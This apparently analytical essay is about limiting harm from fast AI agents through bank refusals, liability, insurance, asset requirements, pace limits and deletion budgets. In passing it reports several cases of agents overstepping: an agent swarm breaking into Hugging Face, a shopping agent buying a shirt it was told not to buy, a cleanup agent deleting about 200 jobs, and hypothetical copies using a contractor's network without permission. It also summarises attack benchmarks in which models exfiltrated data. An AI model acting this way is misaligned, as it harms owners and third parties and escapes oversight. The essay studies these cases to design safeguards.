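The seller's bank has to cover the refund if a customer disputes a payment and the seller has disappeared. The card networks can also fine the bank, and ultimately expel it, for serving sellers who break the networks' rules. So banks risk their own money and standing, unlike a website that lets anyone open a free account.

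Many banks turn away risky sellers for this reason, but others accept them for higher fees. McCoy and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. The higher fees gave some banks a reason to keep customers that others would have refused.

Banks and payment firms also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a seller takes $1 million a month and the bank keeps 10% for 180 days, the bank holds about $600,000 at any time. The seller may lose all of it if the bank closes the account after a complaint.

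The reserve is literally a bond, and it suits fast agents better than the bond in Klein and Leffler's theory, which is the value of the owner's future business. That value doesn't grow when the owner's agents suddenly make a hundred times as many sales, but a reserve of 10% of sales does. However, a seller who expects the bank to close the account can still keep the other 90%, less fees and costs, so the reserve may do more to protect the bank than to deter the seller.

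### What happened when the banks withdrew

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their original study. Many programmes used the same banks throughout. Others switched, but almost always to a bank the team had already identified, and only one new bank appeared. The sellers could send as much email as they liked, but they had only a few banks through which to receive the money.

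Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes, of which 25 sold medicines and 15 sold pirated software. They attempted 676 orders and completed 429, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained information about roughly 170 complaints brand owners had made against the sellers' accounts.

In mid-February 2011, DnB Nord, a Latvian bank, closed nearly all its accounts of this kind. Several of the largest medicine programmes left their bank in Azerbaijan at about the same time, but found another in the same city. Refusals by one bank at a time evidently had a limited effect.

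Coordinated pressure worked better. In June 2011, Visa increased its fines and tightened its rules for high-risk online sellers, requiring a bank to have $100 million in equity to take on new ones. Brand owners could buy a fake version of their product, see which account received the money, and report that account to the card network, which told the bank to act.

A large software company used this process against pirated copies of its products in late 2011. Until then, four banks had handled almost all the payments to the software programmes. Three of them stopped appearing in the researchers' purchases, and the programmes tried eleven new banks over the following months. Many of the researchers' orders then failed, and one programme accepted only one of the 25 they placed with it during the whole study.

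McCoy and colleagues conclude that the campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software. One of the three banks had failed for unrelated reasons, so the complaints can't explain every change. Some sellers had also learned to recognise undercover buyers and may have turned the researchers away while still serving real customers.

The campaign against medicine sellers was less thorough and did less damage. Some programmes closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer orders, but many kept trading.

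### How quickly must a bank refuse?

Both studies support the view that counterparties can limit an account no matter how fast it works. The spammers could send almost unlimited email and had hardly any reputation, but their income depended on a few banks. Once a bank closed a seller's account, every later payment to that account failed, however many emails the seller sent.

But closing the account took time. The researchers were buying from these programmes in autumn 2010. The effective campaign against the software sellers began about a year later, and the sellers went on taking payments in the meantime.

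Two delays matter here, and a simple formula shows how they combine. If a bank takes D weeks to close an account and the seller takes S weeks to open another, then the seller can trade for this fraction of the time:

D / (D + S)

Suppose opening a new bank account takes three weeks. If each bank takes a year to act, the seller can trade about 95% of the time, so the refusals only briefly interrupt its business. If each bank takes a week, that falls to 25%. Setting up a new web address takes a few minutes, so even a very quick refusal would barely affect the seller.

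Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to any bank that served the spammers, using a list that researchers would keep up to date with test purchases. They thought the issuers could stay ahead of the sellers, because a few purchases could identify a new bank sooner than a seller could find the next one. They expected political resistance, but noted that American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments.

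The sellers' payment firms later built systems to detect and block test purchases while letting real customers through, as McCoy describes in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*. They also shared lists of suspected investigators. Without a test purchase, investigators can't find out which account to complain about, so D becomes longer again.

Agents could help a seller make more sales before others refuse to deal with it. If they sold ten times as fast, one week would bring in as much as ten weeks had before. But they would need ten times as many customers a week, and spammers found customers hard to win even though they reached enormous numbers of people. Speed matters more where the other side responds automatically, as Google's systems did when strangers ran up charges on other people's accounts.

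The studies also concern only people who wanted to be paid. No bank could have stopped the student who flooded the FCC with comments, because he had nothing to sell. Banks also couldn't recall spam that had already been delivered. A bank's refusal removed the reason to send more, but this deters only senders who want money and notice that it has stopped coming.

### Refusing before the agent acts

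Counterparties can refuse to deal with agents before any bad conduct occurs. Amazon's block on purchases by Meta's Muse applies even to agents that have never harmed anyone. A shop that refuses every order from an agent has made its decision before the first order arrives, so there is no delay in its response, however many agents there are.

A shop can only refuse agents it recognises, and some large banks already struggle to recognise them, so a rule against agents may catch mainly the ones that identify themselves. An honest owner's agent would then have a worse chance of buying something than one that passes for a human. The payment firms that served counterfeiters had similar trouble recognising undercover buyers, and put considerable effort into solving it.

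A general refusal also affects people who have done nothing wrong. When curl closed its reporting channel for a month, it turned away careful researchers too. A shop that blocks all agents loses their owners' business, and the loss grows as more people shop through agents. Reputation lets counterparties be more selective, but only once they have some conduct to judge.

Shops are also much easier to replace than banks. An owner whose agent can't buy from Amazon can send it to another shop. The software pirates of 2011 needed a bank that would take card payments for stolen goods, and very few banks would.

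## What happens when the harm is larger than the owner can pay for?

A bank can stop further payments by closing the account, but that doesn't compensate anyone the agents have already harmed. To get compensation, the injured person has to sue the owner. Owners who expect such lawsuits have a reason to supervise their agents before anything goes wrong, even if a case would take years to reach court.

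That reason is stronger when the owner has more to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls people *judgment-proof* if they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. He gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can't collect more than $30,000, so this person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000.

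### When $50,000 of care isn't worth it

Suppose an owner's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, perhaps by wiping another company's records. For $50,000 a year, the owner could hire someone to review the agents' riskiest actions, which would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) would fall from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so the review would save society twice what it costs.

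An owner with $1 million has much less reason to pay for the review. This owner can't lose more than $1 million, so the review reduces the owner's own expected loss from $20,000 a year to $10,000. The review costs $50,000, so an owner who cares only about money wouldn't buy it.

If care costs c and lowers the yearly chance of harm by d, an owner with assets A who might cause harm H will pay for the care only if

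d × min(A, H) > c

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. In the example, this is true once the owner has more than $5 million. An owner can therefore be too poor to pay for all the harm but still rich enough to want to prevent it.

This assumes *strict liability*, under which owners pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a *negligence* rule, owners pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the review as reasonable care, hiring the reviewer removes the owner's whole 2% risk of paying, so the review makes sense for anyone with more than $2.5 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, though those with very little will still take too little care.

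Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable supervision of fast agents. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If he is right, a court would probably have to judge the controls an owner set up beforehand, because no owner could have watched every act.

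Low assets also affect whether people run risky agents at all. Without the reviewer, the owner with $1 million expects to lose $20,000 a year to lawsuits, but the agents cause an expected $200,000 of harm. A business that earns $60,000 a year from these agents looks profitable to the owner even though it costs other people more than it earns.

Adding agents can make an owner judgment-proof, because the potential harm grows with the number of agents while the owner's assets stay the same. If one agent can cause at most $100,000 of harm, an owner with $1 million can pay for it in full. If a hundred copies each cause that much harm by making the same mistake on the same day, the total is $10 million, and the owner can pay the victims only a tenth of what they lost.

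An owner's assets cap what victims can collect, not how much harm the agents can do. This cap may even increase harm, because it weakens the owner's reason to supervise. Owners also care about their reputation and conscience, and many would dread bankruptcy more than the financial loss alone would suggest. But these motives vary among owners, and victims can't count on them.

### Acts that the owner never authorised

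Owners don't have to pay for harm their agent causes if the law doesn't hold them responsible for it. An employer's responsibility for a human employee's actions often depends on whose purposes the employee was serving. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart would be liable if a manager had ordered the killings, or if the company could easily have prevented them by choosing or monitoring the employee better. Otherwise, only the employee would normally be liable.

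Owners of software can't use this argument so easily. The Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A company therefore can't claim that its agent was pursuing its own ends. Nearly every American state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Its owner would probably owe the money even if they hadn't wanted to pay that much.

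The best-known decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline tried to blame its chatbot for telling a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result, but the tribunal's decision does not bind them. The case also concerned a wrong answer on the company's own website, a much simpler matter than an agent that signs contracts or breaks into computers.

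Break-ins are harder to blame on an owner. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who gain access intentionally, and an owner may not know what an agent is doing. A victim could still argue that the owner was negligent.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it.

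The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, not the owners who use them, and people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose agent had bought the wrong thing.

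Congress is considering two bills on agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July 2026. It went to the commerce committee the same day and appears to have gone no further. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user, or who should bear the loss if a properly identified agent acts without permission. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

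The other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would apply to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would also be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This would close part of the gap left by the requirement of intent, but victims' compensation would still depend on whether the person responsible could pay.

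### Finding out whose agent it was

Victims can't sue an owner they can't identify. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that economists should distinguish people who can't pay from people who can't be found, because earlier work used the same terms for both.

A rich owner whose agents are hard to trace may be no more careful than a poor one. Suppose a billionaire runs the agents in the earlier example and victims have a 10% chance of tracing them. The $50,000 review still prevents $100,000 of expected harm, but the billionaire would expect to pay for only a tenth of that. The review therefore saves the billionaire $10,000, the same amount it saved the owner with $1 million.

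Agents can be hard to trace even when their owner is a large company. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Dickinson Wright describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, which someone trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

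Arbel and colleagues expect even innocent people to prefer that nobody can trace their agents, because anyone who uses agents risks a lawsuit. Starting a new copy of an AI model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. They describe a fictional household whose AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and one of the agents involved uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to sending the one that authorised the connection.

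Ordinary purchases can be hard to trace in another way. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop records an order from the user's account, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to that instruction. The shop may have accepted a digital permission that the user gave the agent weeks earlier for something else.

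Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, suggests giving each task a reference number that every company involved would record. The shop would check a signed statement of the user's limits before accepting the order, as with AP2's mandates. This would have stopped the purchase as well as explained it. AP2 leaves open who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

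### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *Algorithmic Corporation* or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but people would have to own it, and a public record would name the owners.

An A-corp would act through a secure digital certificate. Its owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The law would treat everything an agent did with the certificate as an act of the A-corp, and the A-corp couldn't argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. A counterparty would know whom to sue, even if the agent it dealt with had existed for only ten seconds.

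The proposal also tries to make penalties deter software that has no money of its own. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power its agents need. If a court took some of these away, the agents would be less able to pursue their goals, so competent agents would try to avoid breaking the law. This deterrent depends on agents planning ahead and looking after their resources. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, failed to do this when it sold tungsten cubes at a loss, even though its instructions warned of bankruptcy.

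The A-corp would give its owners limited liability, which could make the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose the owner with $1 million puts $10,000 into an A-corp and lets it run the risky agents. If the owner can lose only that $10,000, the $50,000 review saves the owner $100 a year instead of $10,000. Victims would know whom to sue but could recover very little money.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would remain liable under existing law in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. Courts can sometimes make the owners of an ordinary company pay its debts already, for example when the owners have left it with too little money. Where no person could have prevented the harm, making the owner pay would not make anyone more careful. Limited liability would also encourage people to use A-corps instead of sending out anonymous agents. These are reasonable points about incentives,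 but a victim who has lost $10 million might still be able to collect only $10,000.

### Making owners buy insurance

An owner with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. For the owner with $1 million and no reviewer, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $200,000 a year. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover liability the owner couldn't pay anyway.

A law could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The owner would then pay for all the expected harm through the premium, and would give up any agents that weren't worth that cost. The effect on how careful owners are depends on whether the insurer can check that they employ a reviewer. If it can, it can halve the premium to $100,000 for owners who do. If it can't, every owner pays the same premium, and a fully insured owner gains nothing by paying for a review.

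The table shows whether, by Shavell's reasoning, each of three owners would pay $50,000 for the review. The insured owners have full cover under strict liability.

| Owner's assets | Uninsured, strict liability | Uninsured, negligence rule | Insured, insurer can check | Insured, insurer can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | No | Yes | No |
| $4 million | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| $6 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

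Without insurance, the owner with $6 million would pay for the review. If the law forced this owner to buy full cover from an insurer who couldn't check whether the review was done, the owner would stop paying for the review. Compulsory insurance can therefore make some owners less careful.

Insurers may find agents easier to check than people, because software can record everything it does. Warner's bill would require the agents it covers to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and an insurer could ask for similar records or insist on a hard cap. But even with full records, an insurer would still need to know which acts are dangerous, and it has few past claims to learn from.

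At the start of 2026, some insurers were withdrawing from these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An owner whose policy contains such a clause may have no cover for harm caused by an agent. Other firms were selling policies specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies that face claims because an AI tool performs worse than expected. This doesn't cover everything an agent might do, since an agent can also cause harm while performing as expected.

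### A minimum amount of money

The law could instead require owners to have a minimum amount of money before they run agents. In the example, slightly more than $5 million would be enough, because every owner allowed to run the agents would then choose to pay for the review. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is generally lower than the harm. A higher minimum shuts out more people whose activities are worthwhile and adds little to the care the rest take.

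Even the lower minimum would exclude some people it shouldn't, such as an owner with $1 million whose agents earn $300,000 a year. That owner could pay for the review and the remaining $100,000 of expected harm and still make a profit. Compulsory insurance would let this owner continue, but it would exclude anyone who can't afford the premium. Shavell concludes that insurance is the better requirement if insurers can observe how careful people are. If they can't, a minimum amount of assets may be better, because it doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful for those who meet it.

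A fixed minimum also works less well when one owner can run any number of agents. If a rule requires $100,000 because that is the most harm one agent can do, the amount is far too low for an owner who later starts a thousand. The requirement would have to rise with the number of agents or the harm they could do together, and someone would have to keep count of the agents. Owners can also move their money out of a court's reach after meeting the requirement.

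### Taking the money back

The simplest remedy for an agent's bad purchase may be to reverse the payment. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards, Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

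Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind. If an agent counts as someone the owner has trusted with a card, the owner will often have to pay. If it counts as the owner's tool, the owner has arguably made the payment personally. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks existing rules on unauthorised payments offer only partial guidance on agents, so a dispute over the $30 shirt could go either way.

Reversing a payment also moves the loss to someone else, usually the seller. A seller who has already shipped the goods may have done nothing wrong, like the people who sold shares to Knight Capital. If sellers often lose money this way, they may refuse orders from agents. And reversal can undo only a payment. It can't restore a company's deleted records or make readers forget a false post.

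### Someone with more to lose

The judgment-proof problem does not apply to owners who can pay. In the earlier example, a company with $10 million would hire the reviewer this year because it might otherwise lose a lawsuit several years from now. This is a good argument for the assets-and-standing view wherever owners are rich enough, victims can trace the agents, and the owners understand the risk.

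Richer companies may also supervise an owner who has little to lose. Suppose a bank with billions in assets had to pay for all the harm done by agents using its accounts. The review would save the bank $100,000 in expected payments, so the bank would insist that the owner hire a reviewer or take the account elsewhere. Shavell calls this *vicarious liability*, and finds that it improves care if the company that has to pay can observe what the other party does. If the company can't, it may charge everyone more, which leaves careful owners worse off and gives careless ones no reason to change.

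Banks can see payments, and they already risk refunds and fines when they serve dishonest sellers. They don't see an agent's posts or its attempts to guess a password. Platforms see the posts, but a US law, Section 230, generally protects them from liability for what their users publish. A platform may still remove 100,000 false posts about a politician to keep its readers and advertisers, even though it generally wouldn't have to pay her for the harm.

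Warner's bill would give platforms less freedom to refuse agents. The platforms it covers would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, without favouring their own. They could set security conditions and block malicious agents, but would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which could review them. Many owners could then use their agents on more platforms, but a platform might hesitate to block an agent that merely looked suspicious.

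The companies that develop agents have more money than most owners and know more about how the agents behave. The AI Agent Accountability Act would give these companies a stronger reason to prevent hacking. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract doesn't normally stop someone who didn't sign it from suing the provider. At most, it lets the provider recover the money from the customer afterwards, and a customer with $1 million can't cover a $10 million loss.

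## Do pace limits do anything that money and standing do not?

If an owner can't pay for the harm their agents might do, it matters how much they can do before somebody stops them. A pace limit restricts this directly, and some versions cap spending in a given time as well as the number of acts. Supporters of the assets-and-standing view could agree that such limits are useful but deny that they are a separate constraint, because companies let customers with good records go faster than newcomers. On this argument, a higher pace limit is one of the benefits of good standing.

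### What a payment record buys

The Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use Google's models, fits this description well. According to Google's *Billing*, a customer who links a billing account enters Tier 1. Google automatically moves the customer up a tier once they have paid a certain amount and enough time has passed since their first payment. Each tier has a monthly spending cap, and Google also limits what many customers can spend in any ten minutes. The last column of the table shows how soon an account that always spent at its speed limit would reach its monthly cap.

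| Tier | What the customer needs | Monthly cap | Limit per 10 minutes | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | $10 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | $50 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 | 16 hours 40 minutes or more |

The monthly cap covers everything on the billing account, so an owner who gives each of a thousand agents its own key still has one cap. The speed limits may be easier to get around, because Google applies them to each project separately. An owner who spread the agents over ten projects might be able to spend ten times as fast.

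OpenAI requires only money to raise a customer's monthly usage limit. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $5 of credit may use up to $500 worth a month. Buying $100 in total raises the limit to $5,000, and buying $500 raises it to $200,000, with no waiting period listed. The limit only permits spending, and customers on prepaid credit still have to buy what they use. OpenAI used to require a wait as well. An older list of tiers, which someone quoted on its forum in *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, required $1,000 and 30 days for the highest tier.

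Anthropic, by contrast, has stopped basing tiers on payment. An earlier version of its *Rate limits* required a deposit and a wait, but *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* now says that no deposit or purchase will move a customer up and that tiers depend on how an account has behaved.

All three companies therefore raise speed limits partly as a reward for good standing. But even customers with perfect records have limits, and OpenAI's reasons for having them help explain why. One is to prevent abuse, which a good record makes less likely. The others are to share the service fairly and to keep its computers from overloading, and a rich, honest customer can overload them as easily as anyone else.

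### Spending that earns permission to spend

Automatic promotion causes a problem when an agent gets stuck in a loop and spends as fast as it can. Suppose this happens to an owner who opened a Gemini account two months ago, has paid Google almost nothing, and has switched on auto-reload, which buys more credit by card whenever the balance runs low.

At $10 every ten minutes, the agent spends $100 in 100 minutes, and the payments for that credit move the account into Tier 2. At $50 every ten minutes, it needs another three hours to bring the total to $1,000 and reach Tier 3. In about five hours, the agent's own spending has raised its speed limit from $60 an hour to $1,200 an hour, and its monthly cap from $250 to at least $20,000. This assumes that the card charges keep going through, that Google processes each promotion within its usual ten minutes, and that the owner has not set the optional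 monthly limit on reloads. A thief raised the cap on Jesse Davies's account in Australia in much the same way.

Spending faster doesn't shorten the waiting periods. On an account that made its first payment yesterday, the same loop would have to stop at $250, because Tier 2 would still be two days away. Providers have good reason to require a minimum account age, because it is a kind of standing that agents can't earn by working faster. OpenAI's published thresholds don't include this requirement. Neither does another Gemini service from Google Cloud, where spending over the past 30 days alone sets the customer's baseline speed. Customers can exceed that baseline when there is spare capacity, though, so it works more as a priority level than as a safety limit.

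Anthropic's rule blocks the most direct way to get higher limits, since buying credit doesn't earn a promotion. But according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, limits rise automatically as a customer builds up a history of use, and an agent stuck in a loop could build up that history too. The rule helps only if Anthropic can tell a growing business's use from use caused by a fault.

An owner can avoid the problem by setting a lower cap that doesn't rise. As Stephen and Babar explain, a monthly cap that a Google customer sets for their own project stays in place until the customer changes it, even if the tier changes.

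OpenAI also limits how quickly an account can increase its use. As a rule of thumb, a customer who already sends a million tokens (small chunks of text) a minute should increase this by no more than half every 15 minutes. At that rate, it takes about two and a quarter hours to reach 40 million a minute, the highest standard limit for OpenAI's Astra model. If use grows faster, OpenAI can refuse requests that are within the account's other limits. This kind of limit suits an account that suddenly does far more than usual, which is when the prospect of losing future business restrains the owner least.

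### Ten minutes at a known price

Google's project spending caps can take effect about ten minutes late. Its speed limits also apply over ten minutes, so together they should keep spending beyond the cap to about $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier.

Google began documenting the speed limits in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), about four months after a thief ran up $82,314 on a Mexican company's account. Even the highest limit in the table would have kept a 48-hour bill on one project to $57,600. But the limits don't apply to every account, and they would take effect too late if Google relied on the same delayed billing figures that it uses for the project caps.

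Customers who pay in advance have a similar problem. Google now puts new customers on prepaid credit by default and stops all their keys when the balance reaches zero, but it warns that the balance can go negative because its systems take time to cut off usage.

A pace limit also gives people time to notice a mistake, which a larger balance or a better reputation would not. OpenAI's *Spend limits* advises customers to set alerts early enough to investigate unexpected use before a cap takes effect. How early depends on how fast the agents spend. If an owner with a $10,000 cap gets an alert at $8,000, agents that spend $20,000 an hour will use up the rest in six minutes. At $500 an hour, the owner has four hours to find out what went wrong.

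Some actions cost no money. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an accident at Anthropic, where Sachin Malhotra works on the systems that test and merge code. A cleanup agent listed computing jobs it considered no longer useful and prepared to delete them. The filter that should have selected those jobs was empty, so the command matched every job. The command deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting around 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs whose progress may not have been saved.

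The deletions cost nothing, so no spending cap could have stopped them. Malhotra's standing made them possible, because the agent was using his credentials and he had permission to delete everything it deleted. A limit on the number of deletions would have worked even though they were free, just as NIH's limit of six applications a year works however much money a researcher has.

### What a speed limit gets in the way of

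Honest work often comes in bursts. An accountant's agents may do little for weeks and then have to file a hundred tax returns in a day. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so an agent that sends ten requests together can have some refused even if it sends nothing else that minute.

A shared limit also lets one faulty agent hold up the others. OpenAI counts failed requests toward a customer's limit, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request can use up the allowance shared by every agent on the account. Anthropic lets customers divide their allowance among separate workspaces to prevent this. As with money, though, dividing it means one group of agents may run short while another has some left over.

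Automatic promotion can go wrong for honest customers as well. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports paying enough to qualify for Tier 2. One Google page showed the account in Tier 2, but another still showed Tier 1, and Google kept enforcing the lower monthly cap, which stopped the customer's product from generating images. This is only one customer's report, but it shows how an error in a customer's recorded standing can stop legitimate work.

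Choosing the right speed is also hard. NIH's limit holds researchers to the old human pace, even one who can now produce ten good applications a year with legitimate help. AI companies instead set limits far above human pace. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for its Opus 5.5 model is 4,000 requests a minute. It also allows a customer to send 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar items, so an owner could start a thousand agents in under four minutes. These limits protect Anthropic's computers and restrain spending. They have little to do with how many emails or grant applications other people can handle, because a single request to a model can produce an email to a thousand people.

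A pace limit on acts also fails to restrict their size, as with Leeson's and Kerviel's trades.

### $10,000 in total or $500 an hour

Suppose an owner with a large credit line wants to restrict fifty purchasing agents. The owner could cap their spending at $10,000 in total or at $500 an hour, with software checking the limit before every order. The table shows how much the agents could commit under each cap and under both together.

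| What the agents try to do | $10,000 in total | $500 an hour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one mistaken order for $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Place mistaken $50 orders until someone notices after 8 hours | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Do the same until someone notices after a week | $10,000 | $84,000 | $10,000 |
| Buy twelve office chairs for $2,400, as the owner wants | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |

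If the agents tried to place $20,000 worth of small orders an hour, they would reach the total cap in half an hour, long before the owner noticed. The hourly cap does better over a working day but allows the loss to grow for as long as nobody looks. With both caps, the loss grows slowly and then stops. If M is the total cap, r the hourly cap and t the number of hours before someone notices, the agents can commit at most

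min(M, r × t)

The hourly cap blocks the $9,000 order because it limits dollars spent. If the owner had allowed ten orders an hour, that order would have gone through. But the dollar cap also blocks the $2,400 order for chairs, and waiting won't help the agents because $2,400 is more than they can spend in any single hour.

The owner could solve this by letting unused allowance build up to, say, $2,500 and refill at $500 an hour. Anthropic's limits on requests refill continuously in a similar way. The agents could then buy the chairs at once, but would have to wait nearly five hours before another purchase of that size. If b is the largest allowance that can build up, the limit becomes

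min(M, b + r × t)

In eight hours, mistaken orders could now total $6,500 instead of $4,000, and a single mistaken order for $2,500 would go through. The owner has to decide whether the convenience is worth the extra risk. Neither cap would stop an agent from deleting the company's customer records, because that costs nothing and takes one command.

### A budget for deletions

Malhotra argues against banning all deletions by agents, which Anthropic could have done after losing the 200 jobs. He says an agent will eventually have a good reason to delete something, and a person will end up doing the deletions for it all day. He proposes a budget that depends on how much the agent can do, how quickly, what it can undo by itself and who will notice.

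A neighbouring team at Anthropic has put part of this into practice. Its system allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each type of resource in each *namespace*, a section of the shared computers that may belong to one engineer. The allowance refills automatically, so routine cleanup needs no approval. People can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override doesn't work inside an agent's session.

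Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup agent after a few tens of deletions. That depends on how the system counts deletions. If each of 20 engineers had ten jobs in their own namespace, a limit of ten per namespace would have let the agent delete all 200. As with virtual cards, there needs to be a limit on the total as well as on each namespace.

A pace limit also depends on one part of standing, an identity that the agent can't change. If an agent can choose the name on its requests, it can use up one allowance and start again under a new name. Malhotra gives the example of an agent that calls itself "Sachin" and then "Sachin two". At Anthropic, every request passes through separate software that adds the agent's identity, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity.

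Some of Malhotra's other rules cover acts that are dangerous even when rare. One of his team's agents may switch a software test back on, because a mistake will make the test fail where everyone can see it, but it may not switch a test off, because a faulty program could then pass unnoticed. A second person must approve any act that the agent can't undo or whose damage would be unacceptable, which covers the single large act that a pace limit misses.

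Malhotra's team also writes instructions for its agents, and he reports that one of them works about 80% of the time. The software that enforces a numerical limit doesn't process the agent's reasons, so no argument can get an exception.

### Six ceilings and no clock

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a more formal budget that agents pass to one another. It has six ceilings for each session:

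- how many times agents can hand work on to further agents
- the total damage their acts could do, which Muruaga calls the *blast radius*
- how many irreversible acts they can perform
- how sensitive the data they use can be
- how far they can combine work across different domains
- how much they can spend on computing

A sub-agent's ceiling can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against that ceiling. Muruaga proves that the possible damage therefore can't grow as work passes down a chain of agents. The proof covers one chain at a time, so sub-agents working side by side also need a shared count of what they use.

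The ceilings don't limit acts per hour, so an agent may use its whole allowance in a second, but then it has to stop. Unlike a spending cap, they also cover free acts, and the ceiling on irreversible acts could have protected Anthropic's jobs. But the budget belongs to a session, so an owner's agents could presumably get a new one by starting another session. Muruaga acknowledges that the software doesn't notice a forbidden combination of acts if an agent spreads it over two sessions. A limit on how many sessions an account can start per hour would reduce both problems.

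Muruaga has built a working version, but the published evidence comes from benchmark tests, not from businesses that use it. When the researcher forced the model to attempt an attack, it succeeded in sending private data out 75 to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. Those results came mainly from rules against combining certain acts, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, so they are little evidence of how well the six ceilings work. The system did less well against single harmful acts that the agent had permission to perform. In one set of 510 such attacks, about 60% still succeeded.

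The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person was available to approve risky acts and by 13.9 points when nobody was.

### Limits that travel with the payment

An owner can use the mandates in AP2, the payment specification behind the chair purchase, to limit how much an agent may spend, which shops it may use, and how long its permission lasts.

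An expiry time prevents an agent from using an old permission long after the owner has stopped thinking about it, but it doesn't limit the agent's pace. An agent that has until midnight to spend $400 can spend it all immediately. However, AP2 doesn't let an agent reuse a mandate after a successful purchase, so an owner could control the pace by issuing one mandate an hour. That would put a hard limit on the number and size of purchases, as long as the agent had no other way to pay.

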